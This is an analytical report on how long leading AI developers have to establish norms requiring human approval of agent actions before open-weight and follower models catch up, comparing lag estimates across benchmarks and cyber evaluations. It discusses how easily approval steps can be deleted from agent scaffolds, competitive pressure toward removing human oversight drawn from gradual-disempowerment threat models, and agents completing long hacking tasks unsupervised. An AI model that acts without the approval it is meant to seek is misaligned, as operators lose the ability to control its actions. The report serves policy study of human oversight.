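# How long leading AI developers have to set norms for human control before followers and open-weight models catch up

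## What would it mean for a few developers to set the rules on AI autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it carry out tasks in many steps, such as running code, sending messages or placing orders. A few companies make the models that most agents run on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, almost all of which relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Because there are so few suppliers, they could in principle agree on which actions an agent may take only with a person's consent. How long that agreement would remain effective depends on how soon another developer sells or gives away an agent that is about as good.

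### Agents, scaffolds and weights

A wholesaler might use one agent to buy stock and maintain the code of its online shop. The agent needs an employee's approval before it spends money or changes the live shop. It does everything else alone, including reading stock levels, comparing suppliers and testing code on a copy of the shop.

The model in this arrangement only produces text. After comparing suppliers, it outputs a request in a fixed format to place a certain order at a certain price. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools and memory, reads each request and carries it out. If the request is for a price, the scaffold looks it up at once and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. This loop may run hundreds of times. If the request is for a payment, the scaffold holds it, shows it to the employee and waits for approval. The approval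 step can therefore be a few lines of ordinary code, which whoever controls the scaffold can delete without making the model any worse at picking suppliers.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) builds its framework on this separation. It defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a decision developers can make independently of capability. It sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The wholesaler's employee is an approver. Removing the approval step would make her an observer, even with the same model. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction for organisations, basing an agent's allowed autonomy on how much accountability the organisation will accept. Developers can agree on rules for autonomy only because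 it does not simply follow from capability.

Who can run the model matters too. With a closed model, the wholesaler has access only through a service run by the developer or a partner, and the provider can refuse requests or close the account. With an open-weight model, the wholesaler (or a software firm it hires) downloads the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, and runs the model on machines of its choice without further involvement from the developer.

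But even when a model's weights are closed, a customer can rent access to the model and write their own scaffold, with or without an approval step. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, according to Staufer and colleagues, needs the user's approval for sensitive operations such as checkout. The business-software firm HubSpot runs its Breeze agents only on OpenAI's models, but approval is a default that businesses using the agents can change. Breeze agents triggered automatically by an event in the data can work in the background without approval.

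### Four forms of an autonomy norm

An autonomy norm is a shared rule or expectation about which actions of an agent a person must approve, watch or be able to stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. For approval, it proposes human decisions only at defined points, chosen by risk and reversibility, because agents now take too many steps for a person to check each one. Fewer approvals would be needed as an agent proves reliable. The wholesaler's rule, which covers only money and live systems, is a norm of this kind.

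Such a norm can exist in four forms, which differ mainly in who can undo them.

A product default is an approval step that the developer switches on in its own product. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, command-line agents ask before editing files or running commands, while most browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, proceeds on its own once the user has started it. Developers can adopt a default easily and drop it about as easily, and it doesn't apply to customers who use their own scaffold.

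A trained habit is part of the model itself. The developer trains the model to stop and ask before certain actions, even where the scaffold would let it continue. If an engineer deleted the wholesaler's approval step, the agent would still pause before a large order. Casper and colleagues cite measurements by Anthropic in which agents checked in with their users more often as tasks grew more complex. That is consistent with a trained habit, though it doesn't establish where the behaviour came from. Copies of the weights keep the habit, at least until someone retrains them.

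A provider's terms of use can cover scaffolds that the provider did not write. OpenAI or Anthropic could make human approval of payments a condition of access to its models and cut off customers who break this rule. Violations would be hard to detect, because the provider's servers receive the request that precedes a payment but may receive nothing to show whether an employee read it.

Finally, a rule can bind whoever deploys the agent, whichever developer's model it uses. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes close to this for high-risk systems, which must be designed so that people can oversee them, interrupt them and override their output. A wholesaler's purchasing agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category. A model framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority fits that example better, though it is guidance rather than law. Under the framework, organisations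 should set checkpoints for human approval, triggered by high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour or limits that the user has set.

The leading developers can adopt the default, the habit and the terms of use on their own. A rule on deployers needs a legislature, a regulator or some other outside body, such as an insurer that makes approval a condition of cover. Any of the four can become ineffective even if everyone formally complies. Casper and colleagues recount that Perplexity and Anthropic both warned a US government consultation that people who see many confirmation prompts begin to approve without looking.

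### The argument in steps

The premise about competition comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), which covers more than agents at work. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many incremental improvements in AI, without an abrupt takeover. Competition is one of the mechanisms. A firm that keeps strict human oversight is at a disadvantage against one that hands decisions to AI, and those who resist the pressure are replaced by those who don't. In the example, the wholesaler's order waits overnight for an employee, while a competitor's agent buys the cheap stock at three in the morning.

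Here, the "leading group" means the few developers whose models are the most capable at a given time. A "follower" is a developer that reaches the leading group's earlier level after a delay, whether or not it releases its model weights.

1. Rivalry rewards whoever removes the human. Agents that wait for approval are slower and cost more in staff time, so buyers drift towards agents that don't wait, and developers build what buyers want.
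2. A small leading group could agree not to compete in this way. Each member keeps the approval step as long as the others do.
3. The agreement restrains buyers only while they cannot get a comparable agent elsewhere.
4. Followers supply a comparable agent after a lag.
5. So the norm must take hold, in contracts, working habits or law, before buyers have moved to the followers in large numbers. After that, each member of the leading group has to choose between dropping the norm and losing customers.

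The claim about rivalry probably does not hold for every job. Approving a large order takes a minute, and a wrong order may cost months of profit, so many wholesalers would keep the approval step even without a norm. Casper and colleagues report that doubts about reliability and security are a barrier to the adoption of agents, which pushes buyers towards more control. Pressure from rivals should be strongest where single actions are easy to reverse and the human is the slowest part of the process, as with small code changes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a more general objection to the source of the premise. It criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for their shared assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This objection seems to weaken the century-scale scenario more than the narrow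 claim used here, which needs only agents that can already do some work alone.

Whether a few developers could agree on rules depends partly on the law. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. His main concern is the speed of development, and an agreement on approval steps would ask less of developers. In China, major developers in the AI Industry Development Alliance have made a similar but weaker commitment to notify users of critical operations as they happen, rather than ask for approval. This is a reason not to assume that every follower will lack norms of its own.

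Most of the uncertainty is about what counts as "comparable". The wholesaler only needs an agent that orders stock reliably at a good price, even if better agents exist. According to figures from the measurement platform Larridin, cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), some recent Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the cost of US models, while US models keep an advantage on the most complex work. If that is roughly right, a comparable alternative already exists for much routine work but not for the hardest work.

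### The window and its clock

The lag is the time between the first public model at a given capability level and the first follower's model at that level. The adoption delay is the time between the release of a comparable alternative and buyers moving to it in numbers that matter. Together they make up the window, the time the leading group has to establish a norm:

window = lag + adoption delay

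To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a member of the leading group releases the first model that can run the wholesaler's purchasing unattended, and a follower matches it ten months later. Firms need another six months to test the new agent, let old contracts run out and retrain staff before they switch in large numbers, so the window is 16 months. If the leading group spends the first five months negotiating, 11 remain for the norm to spread. That is enough time for a norm that takes nine months to settle, but not for one that takes two years.

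The window is the sum of the lag and the adoption delay, so a short lag does not by itself mean a short window. But the adoption delay can also be very short. Nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined explicitly let users choose among models from different providers, and a buyer on such a platform may only need to change a setting to switch.

The period for setting norms starts when the first public model can do useful work unattended. Before then, developers lose nothing by keeping a human in control, because nobody has a reason to remove the human from an agent that fails without help. Amodei writes that the models of 2023 could not act as agents in any coherent way, and that today's picture is totally different. The period has no single starting date, because the threshold depends on the job. For simple and repetitive tasks, it very likely began a year or more ago, since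 24 of the 30 agents in the index came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. For the most complex work, it may not have started, since *Defining AI Agents* (2026) still treats fully autonomous agents as a category with no members in operation.

Because the time available depends on the job, a better model from the leading group gives that group new time to set norms only for tasks that earlier models couldn't do. The wholesaler has no reason to care about the new model, since a follower's older model can already do its task.

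### Three views of a short window

Many observers think the leading developers' head start is too short to matter. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) judged that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with their global counterparts or even pulled ahead. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Followers also put pressure on the leaders through price and distribution. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a working paper for a US congressional commission, finds that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and charge far less than their competitors, and that developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. If these estimates hold, a norm that takes years to establish has little chance unless buyers are very slow to switch.

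Others hold that the US lead is longer than it looks in the areas that matter. Public benchmarks compare only public models, and eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap may be widening because US firms hold many models back. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says the real US advantage is in computing power, at about nine to one, though he warns that theft of weights or distillation (training one model on another's outputs) could wipe out the lead in models. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* describes the US advantage in coding agents as large and not visibly closing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also argues that the overall lead is sturdier than most people assume,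 but it names agentic coding as the area where Chinese developers are closest. The two analyses therefore disagree about coding, which is half of what the wholesaler uses its agent for, even though both credit the US with a durable lead. Unreleased models lengthen the window only if their owners can release them when followers get close, because a buyer cannot choose an agent that nobody sells.

Both camps mostly compare the United States with China, as a proxy for comparing the leading developers with followers and entrants, which can come from any country. An entrant is a firm outside the leading group that offers agents, often built on someone else's open-weight model.

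A third group would welcome a short window, because they think the danger is a few companies deciding for everyone how much control people keep. They see rivals with open weights as a check on those companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive wants a slower pace, is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the chief executive's proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Kumari reports that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, counts the concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two major risks of AI. Someone who distrusts a pact among developers can still support human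 approval and want the wholesaler to keep a person in charge of its payments, but would look to a legislature for that rule.

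## How many months behind are followers and open-weight models?

Analysts can estimate a follower's lag by finding the first closed model that matched its test score and comparing the release dates. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released on 4 November 2026. Its score matched that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier, so the lag by this measure was about two months.

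Other estimates from 2026 reach eight months or more. Some of the spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it arises because analysts use different tests, set different standards for "as good", and compare models on different dates.

### Models and tests on one scale

A single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) rarely works for comparisons over several years. Once the best models solve nearly all of it, it no longer separates them, and testers move to harder benchmarks that nobody ran on the old models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, on one scale. An analyst can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

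The research institute Epoch AI publishes a score of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, including some taken from external leaderboards and, for some older tests, some that developers reported themselves. Epoch rescales tests on which a model could score points by guessing, so that guessing counts as zero. Epoch explains that only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, and that a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate.

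The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, borrows its method from exam research. Item response theory treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's capability θ equals the difficulty δ, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole grid of results, then reports θ on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

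CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and rated it at 800 points, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6's 199-point lead implies odds of success of about 3.1 to 1, or 76%. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead implies odds of about 14 to 1, or 93%. Buyers would notice the gap on tasks of about that difficulty, but not on much easier tasks, where all three models would succeed almost every time.

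The formula gives each model a single capability score, θ. A model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at software gets a middling θ, and so does a model with the opposite strengths. "Level with GPT-5" therefore means level on average over a particular mix of tests. CAISI's mix gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

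### Estimates from 2023 to late 2026

Epoch AI first estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, and by about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from January 2023 to October 2025. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it updated the estimate to four months and eight points (90% confidence interval: seven to eleven points).

Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average of the lag on each day of the period. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To test significance, Epoch refits the index many times on resampled test results and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of those fits. An open-weight model can therefore pass while it is still probably the weaker one. If Epoch instead requires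 a strictly higher score, the average lag rises to six months.

Six months also fits the eight-point gap better. Epoch compares that gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other.

The measured lag also depends on which closed model the count starts from, because the best available score rises in steps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch's table, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model that did better, and more than eight if counted from GPT-5, the last closed model that Kimi K2.6 matched. Epoch and Raschka count in roughly the first way. CAISI gives the age of the older model with a similar score, which tends to produce longer lags from the same results.

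CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5 and about eight months behind. It also fitted a trend line to each country's best models, which showed a US lead of roughly eight months. Two months later it tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a lag of six months overall, and less in hacking, where CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with a model from February.

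*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reached the same result for GLM-5.2 with a quite different design. SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself and served the open-weight models as users would have at release. For the latest period, it used four benchmarks of agent work, covering software engineering, web research and customer service in banking. GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

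Cloutier and colleagues also conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with each era of AI development. Epoch found that the lag has grown slightly, but it measures something different. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long followers take to reach the first notable closed model of an era. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the latest era, so by the time a follower reaches that first model, the leaders have usually released two or three more. Three eras are also little evidence on which to base a forecast.

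Raschka's figures are the most recent. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The company describes the index as an item-response estimate of general capability across its own tests. Besides Kimi K3.1 Pro, he measured Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026. Ergo scored at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier.

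| Source | Follower | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model each day | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model each day | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months |
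| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight?

DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. By the test results in the accompanying technical report, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is for the same model in the same spring.

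Both sides may have reported their results accurately. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 90% for V4 Pro and 91% for Opus 4.6. It reproduced DeepSeek's own figure on this test to check that it had set up the model correctly. On three sets of competition math problems, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, slightly higher than Opus 4.6 each time. Someone who saw only these results would agree with DeepSeek.

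V4 Pro compares less well with leading models on tests that DeepSeek's report did not feature. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On the unpublished part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. V4 Pro also fell well behind on hacking challenges.

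CAISI has a stake in comparisons between Chinese and American models, but it committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked those on which V4 Pro did badly. A developer's report comes with no such guarantee. CAISI also ran the model on servers it rented itself, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the results. The estimate of eight months should therefore get more weight than the estimate of two, though part of the difference comes from CAISI's way of counting.

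GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on that test, although it was slightly ahead on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repairs.

### Public tests flatter followers

Epoch lists as a bias in its own estimate that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. According to Cloutier and colleagues, a developer can do this without copying the answers, by building many practice environments that closely resemble a public benchmark's tasks and training the model on them. The score then rises faster than the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

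One comparison from 2026 covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It measures the time from when a closed model first crosses a score threshold, such as 40% or 45%, to when an open-weight model does. The lag is roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too long. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, and a poor installation there can lower the score. Several of the "private" tests have also been partly exposed to the leading developers, which would inflate the leaders' scores.

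The largest recent change came from Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index many companies cite when they launch a model. It added private tests in September 2026 "to prevent gaming", and on 27 October it released version 5, in which tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46.

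Moonshot hadn't yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on that date. The best downloadable models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both at 32 points according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. So the gap for downloadable models was 26 points until Kimi's weights came out eight days later.

The details don't quite support reading the jump from 3 to 12 as the amount by which public tests had overstated the followers' abilities. IT之家 names two tests on which Kimi K3.1 Pro was especially far behind, but Artificial Analysis doesn't list either as private on its method page. Kimi scored 37% against 68% for Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard expert questions, and 34% against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a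 project's maintainer would accept the model's code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of the 25.7% scored by Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a closed model.

New and difficult tests seem to widen the gap even when their questions are public, perhaps because followers have had no time to prepare for them. Keeping the questions secret permanently prevents some of that preparation. The difference between new tests and secret ones matters less to a buyer than to a statistician, because the buyer's own work resembles a test that no developer has seen. A wholesaler's stock system, for example, has its own odd product codes and half-documented software. I expect the lag on such work to be closer to the figure for private tests than the one for public tests, unless the job is so routine that both models do it equally well.

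No one can convert the 12-point gap into months either. The gap on the same index was 6 points in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), but that earlier version of the index used different tests. On the Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time, the best open-weight model was only two months behind in November. Both results come from one company and cover nearly the same set of models.

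### Closed followers and the turnover of the lead

Meta's Muse Spark is a closed model from a company outside the leading group of early 2026. If Meta allowed it, the model could serve a buyer who wants an agent without an approval step as well as a downloaded one could. Muse Spark was released on 8 April 2026 with an ECI of 155.1, a score OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed on 5 February, so it lagged them by about two months. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, also closed, followed later in April with a score of 150.2, close to the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and about as far behind the leaders. Keeping the weights closed therefore evidently doesn't make a follower faster. Meta's shorter lag may instead be due to greater computing power.

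On 17 July 2026, Artificial Analysis counted six developers with a model above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. The top three models came from different developers and were within three points of each other: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 57. The gaps widened again under version 5 of the index. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was eight points behind the leader.

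Google soon caught up, but by early December its Gemini 4 Carbon had already lost first place to Claude Fable 5.2, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. Short leads are normal. The lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks.

Many of those changes were tiny. Epoch's table lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.45 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 at 153.72 in December, and the uncertainty interval around each score is about ten points wide. No buyer could have noticed the difference, and a refit of the index might reverse the order. The count of 17 is therefore better evidence of how close the leading developers are to one another than of who was ahead.

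Because of this closeness, the lag protects the leading group's autonomy norm only against outsiders. If a member of the group defected by dropping a norm it had accepted, buyers would have a comparable agent at once or within weeks, even if open-weight models were still months behind.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

All these estimates count from a model's public release, but the developer has had the model for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the public release of Claude Fable 5. Raschka likewise cautions that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores he compares earlier. Epoch points out that the ECI can include only models with enough public test results, and that leading developers sometimes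 hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

Counting from the end of training instead of from release would lengthen the leaders' head start over followers, by perhaps four months for Fable 5. But followers also need time between training and release, so adding the leader's delay without subtracting the follower's would exaggerate the lead. Outsiders rarely know either delay.

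Access can also differ between customers. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest security model, only to approved security customers. No follower can match it, so customers without approval cannot buy that capability from anyone, and the lag has not begun for them. The lag as defined here covers only what the general public can use, so a lead in models the public cannot use does not lengthen it. A short lag is therefore poor evidence that the laboratories are close in capability.

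### The lag grows between releases

Another problem is that the measured lag keeps growing until the next strong open-weight release, when it suddenly falls. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. The best open-weight score had stayed the same, while the closed model that first reached it had become 29 days older.

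A lag measured on release day is therefore the most favourable figure for a follower, and it understates the wait for most buyers. Suppose open-weight models always arrive 64 days after an equally capable closed model, and a new one comes every 100 days (an invented interval). If the wholesaler's purchasing job needs exactly the level that the new model reaches, the wait was 64 days. If the job needs slightly more than the previous open-weight model could do, the wait was almost 164 days, because the leaders passed that level almost 64 days before the previous open-weight release, and the next one took another 100 days. With steady progress, the average wait over all jobs is 64 + 100/2 = 114 days, or nearly four months.

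That is close to Epoch's figure for early 2026, which averages over every day in the period. The two-month and four-month estimates may therefore describe much the same situation, but they use different indices and models, so the match could be partly luck.

The lag may, however, have been slightly shorter for buyers content to use Moonshot's own service instead of downloading the model. Artificial Analysis had already tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October, before its weights were public.

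### A range for early December 2026

A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models lag by three to eight months, or five months as a single guess. Casper and colleagues give a wider range of three to twelve months, which also covers individual capabilities.

The lower end is Raschka's 93 days for the best open-weight model on 3 December. A shorter figure would reflect the gap only on the day of a release, and would ignore the evidence that composite indices overstate followers' performance. The upper end, ten months, comes from CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro and the shorter private-test estimates. These are based on models from the first half of 2026, and GLM-5.2 and the Kimi K3 series have done better since, so ten months now looks too long for general capability. It could still be right for unusual or difficult work.

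The range also applies only to buyers who will use a model from any country. Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model on 3 December, was 177 days behind, so a firm that rules out Chinese models faces a lag of about six months even on the measure that favors open-weight models.

Closed followers catch up faster. They seem to be zero to three months behind. The low end applies to developers, such as Google, that keep moving in and out of first place.

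## Is the gap as short for agents that work unsupervised?

The gap is probably slightly longer for agents that work unsupervised, though the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for general capability in early 2026. Several tests of long or difficult agent work put the best open-weight models six or seven months behind, while two others show almost no gap. Long tasks matter most here because buyers will keep a person in charge of an agent that loses track of a job halfway through, whether or not a norm requires it.

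Much of the evidence comes from hacking tests, which governments run for security reasons. The tests are useful here only as a measure of how long a model can work towards a goal without help.

### Seventy short tasks and one long one

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the most useful comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. It covers both short and long cyber tasks, with the same two open-weight models.

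The 70 short tasks each call for a specific skill. The easiest 18 need only a general technical background, and the hardest eight normally need ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

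In the long task, a model has to complete 32 steps in order in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4 Pro and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this task, outside the range of four to seven months in AISI's summary.

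For GLM-5.2, the difference between a four-month gap and a seven-month gap is only one Anthropic release, from Opus 4.5 in November to Opus 4.6 in February. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

AISI treats the long task as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for one step or because it can't sustain a long plan. Only the second problem would also affect a wholesaler's purchasing agent. AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly. The networks had no active defenders. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

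The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI did not claim that open-weight models would match these jumps as quickly.

### Kimi K3 on the same network

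Within weeks, AISI and its US counterpart CAISI provided a partial answer by running Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, on the same 32-step task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole task in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

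Small differences in per-step reliability can produce a gap of this size. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the run. A model that completes the task 10% of the time then succeeds at about 93% of steps, because 0.93^32 ≈ 0.10. A model that completes it 65% of the time succeeds at about 98.7% of steps. The two models would seem fairly similar to someone checking one step at a time, but only the second would be usable for the whole job without supervision.

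This is only an illustration, because the real steps are not equally hard and models tend to get stuck at particular ones. Ten runs are also very few, and one success in ten is compatible with a true completion rate from below 1% to about 45%.

The joint assessment doesn't convert its results into months, but two commentators have informally judged how far behind Kimi K3 is. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six, and thought it probably does better on benchmarks than in practice. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI and so not a neutral party, said that in agentic coding it matched "the best public models from Q1 2026", as quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. That would make it roughly four to six months behind.

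Epoch AI has a version of its capability index that covers only hacking. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on that index, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Z.ai's own tests had shown much better results. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had measured GLM-5.3 ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one public benchmark of finding known security flaws.

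Epoch found that followers lag by six or seven months in hacking and four overall, but CAISI placed GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking and six overall. The field itself therefore probably explains little of the difference in lag. AISI's comparison of short and long tasks is better evidence about unattended work because both kinds of task are in the same field, but it covers only two open-weight models and a handful of networks.

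### Long jobs outside hacking

CAISI's private PortBench test is closer to ordinary software work. A model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, which CAISI judged significantly below Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was more than four months older, so GLM-5.2 lagged by more than four months on this test, though the results don't show how much more.

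PortBench is also a secret test, and followers do worse on secret tests regardless of task length, so task length may not be why they lag on this one. Even the best score in CAISI's comparison, 80% for Mythos Preview, means that the program fails one hidden test in five. Few firms would use such a program without having someone review it.

By contrast, an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in late November 2026. The benchmark's 66 tasks require an agent to use a command line to work on problems in software, science, operations and other fields. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, which reports Artificial Analysis' own runs, listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%.

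Each of the test's 66 tasks is worth 1.5 percentage points, so Kimi leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about two tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of such work, each score has a standard error of nearly six points, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. The result still rules out a large deficit for Kimi on this kind of task, where the instructions are clear and a program can check the answer. But Kimi scored barely half as much as GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a newer test with a similar format, so its strength may not extend far beyond the tasks that developers have had time to practise on.

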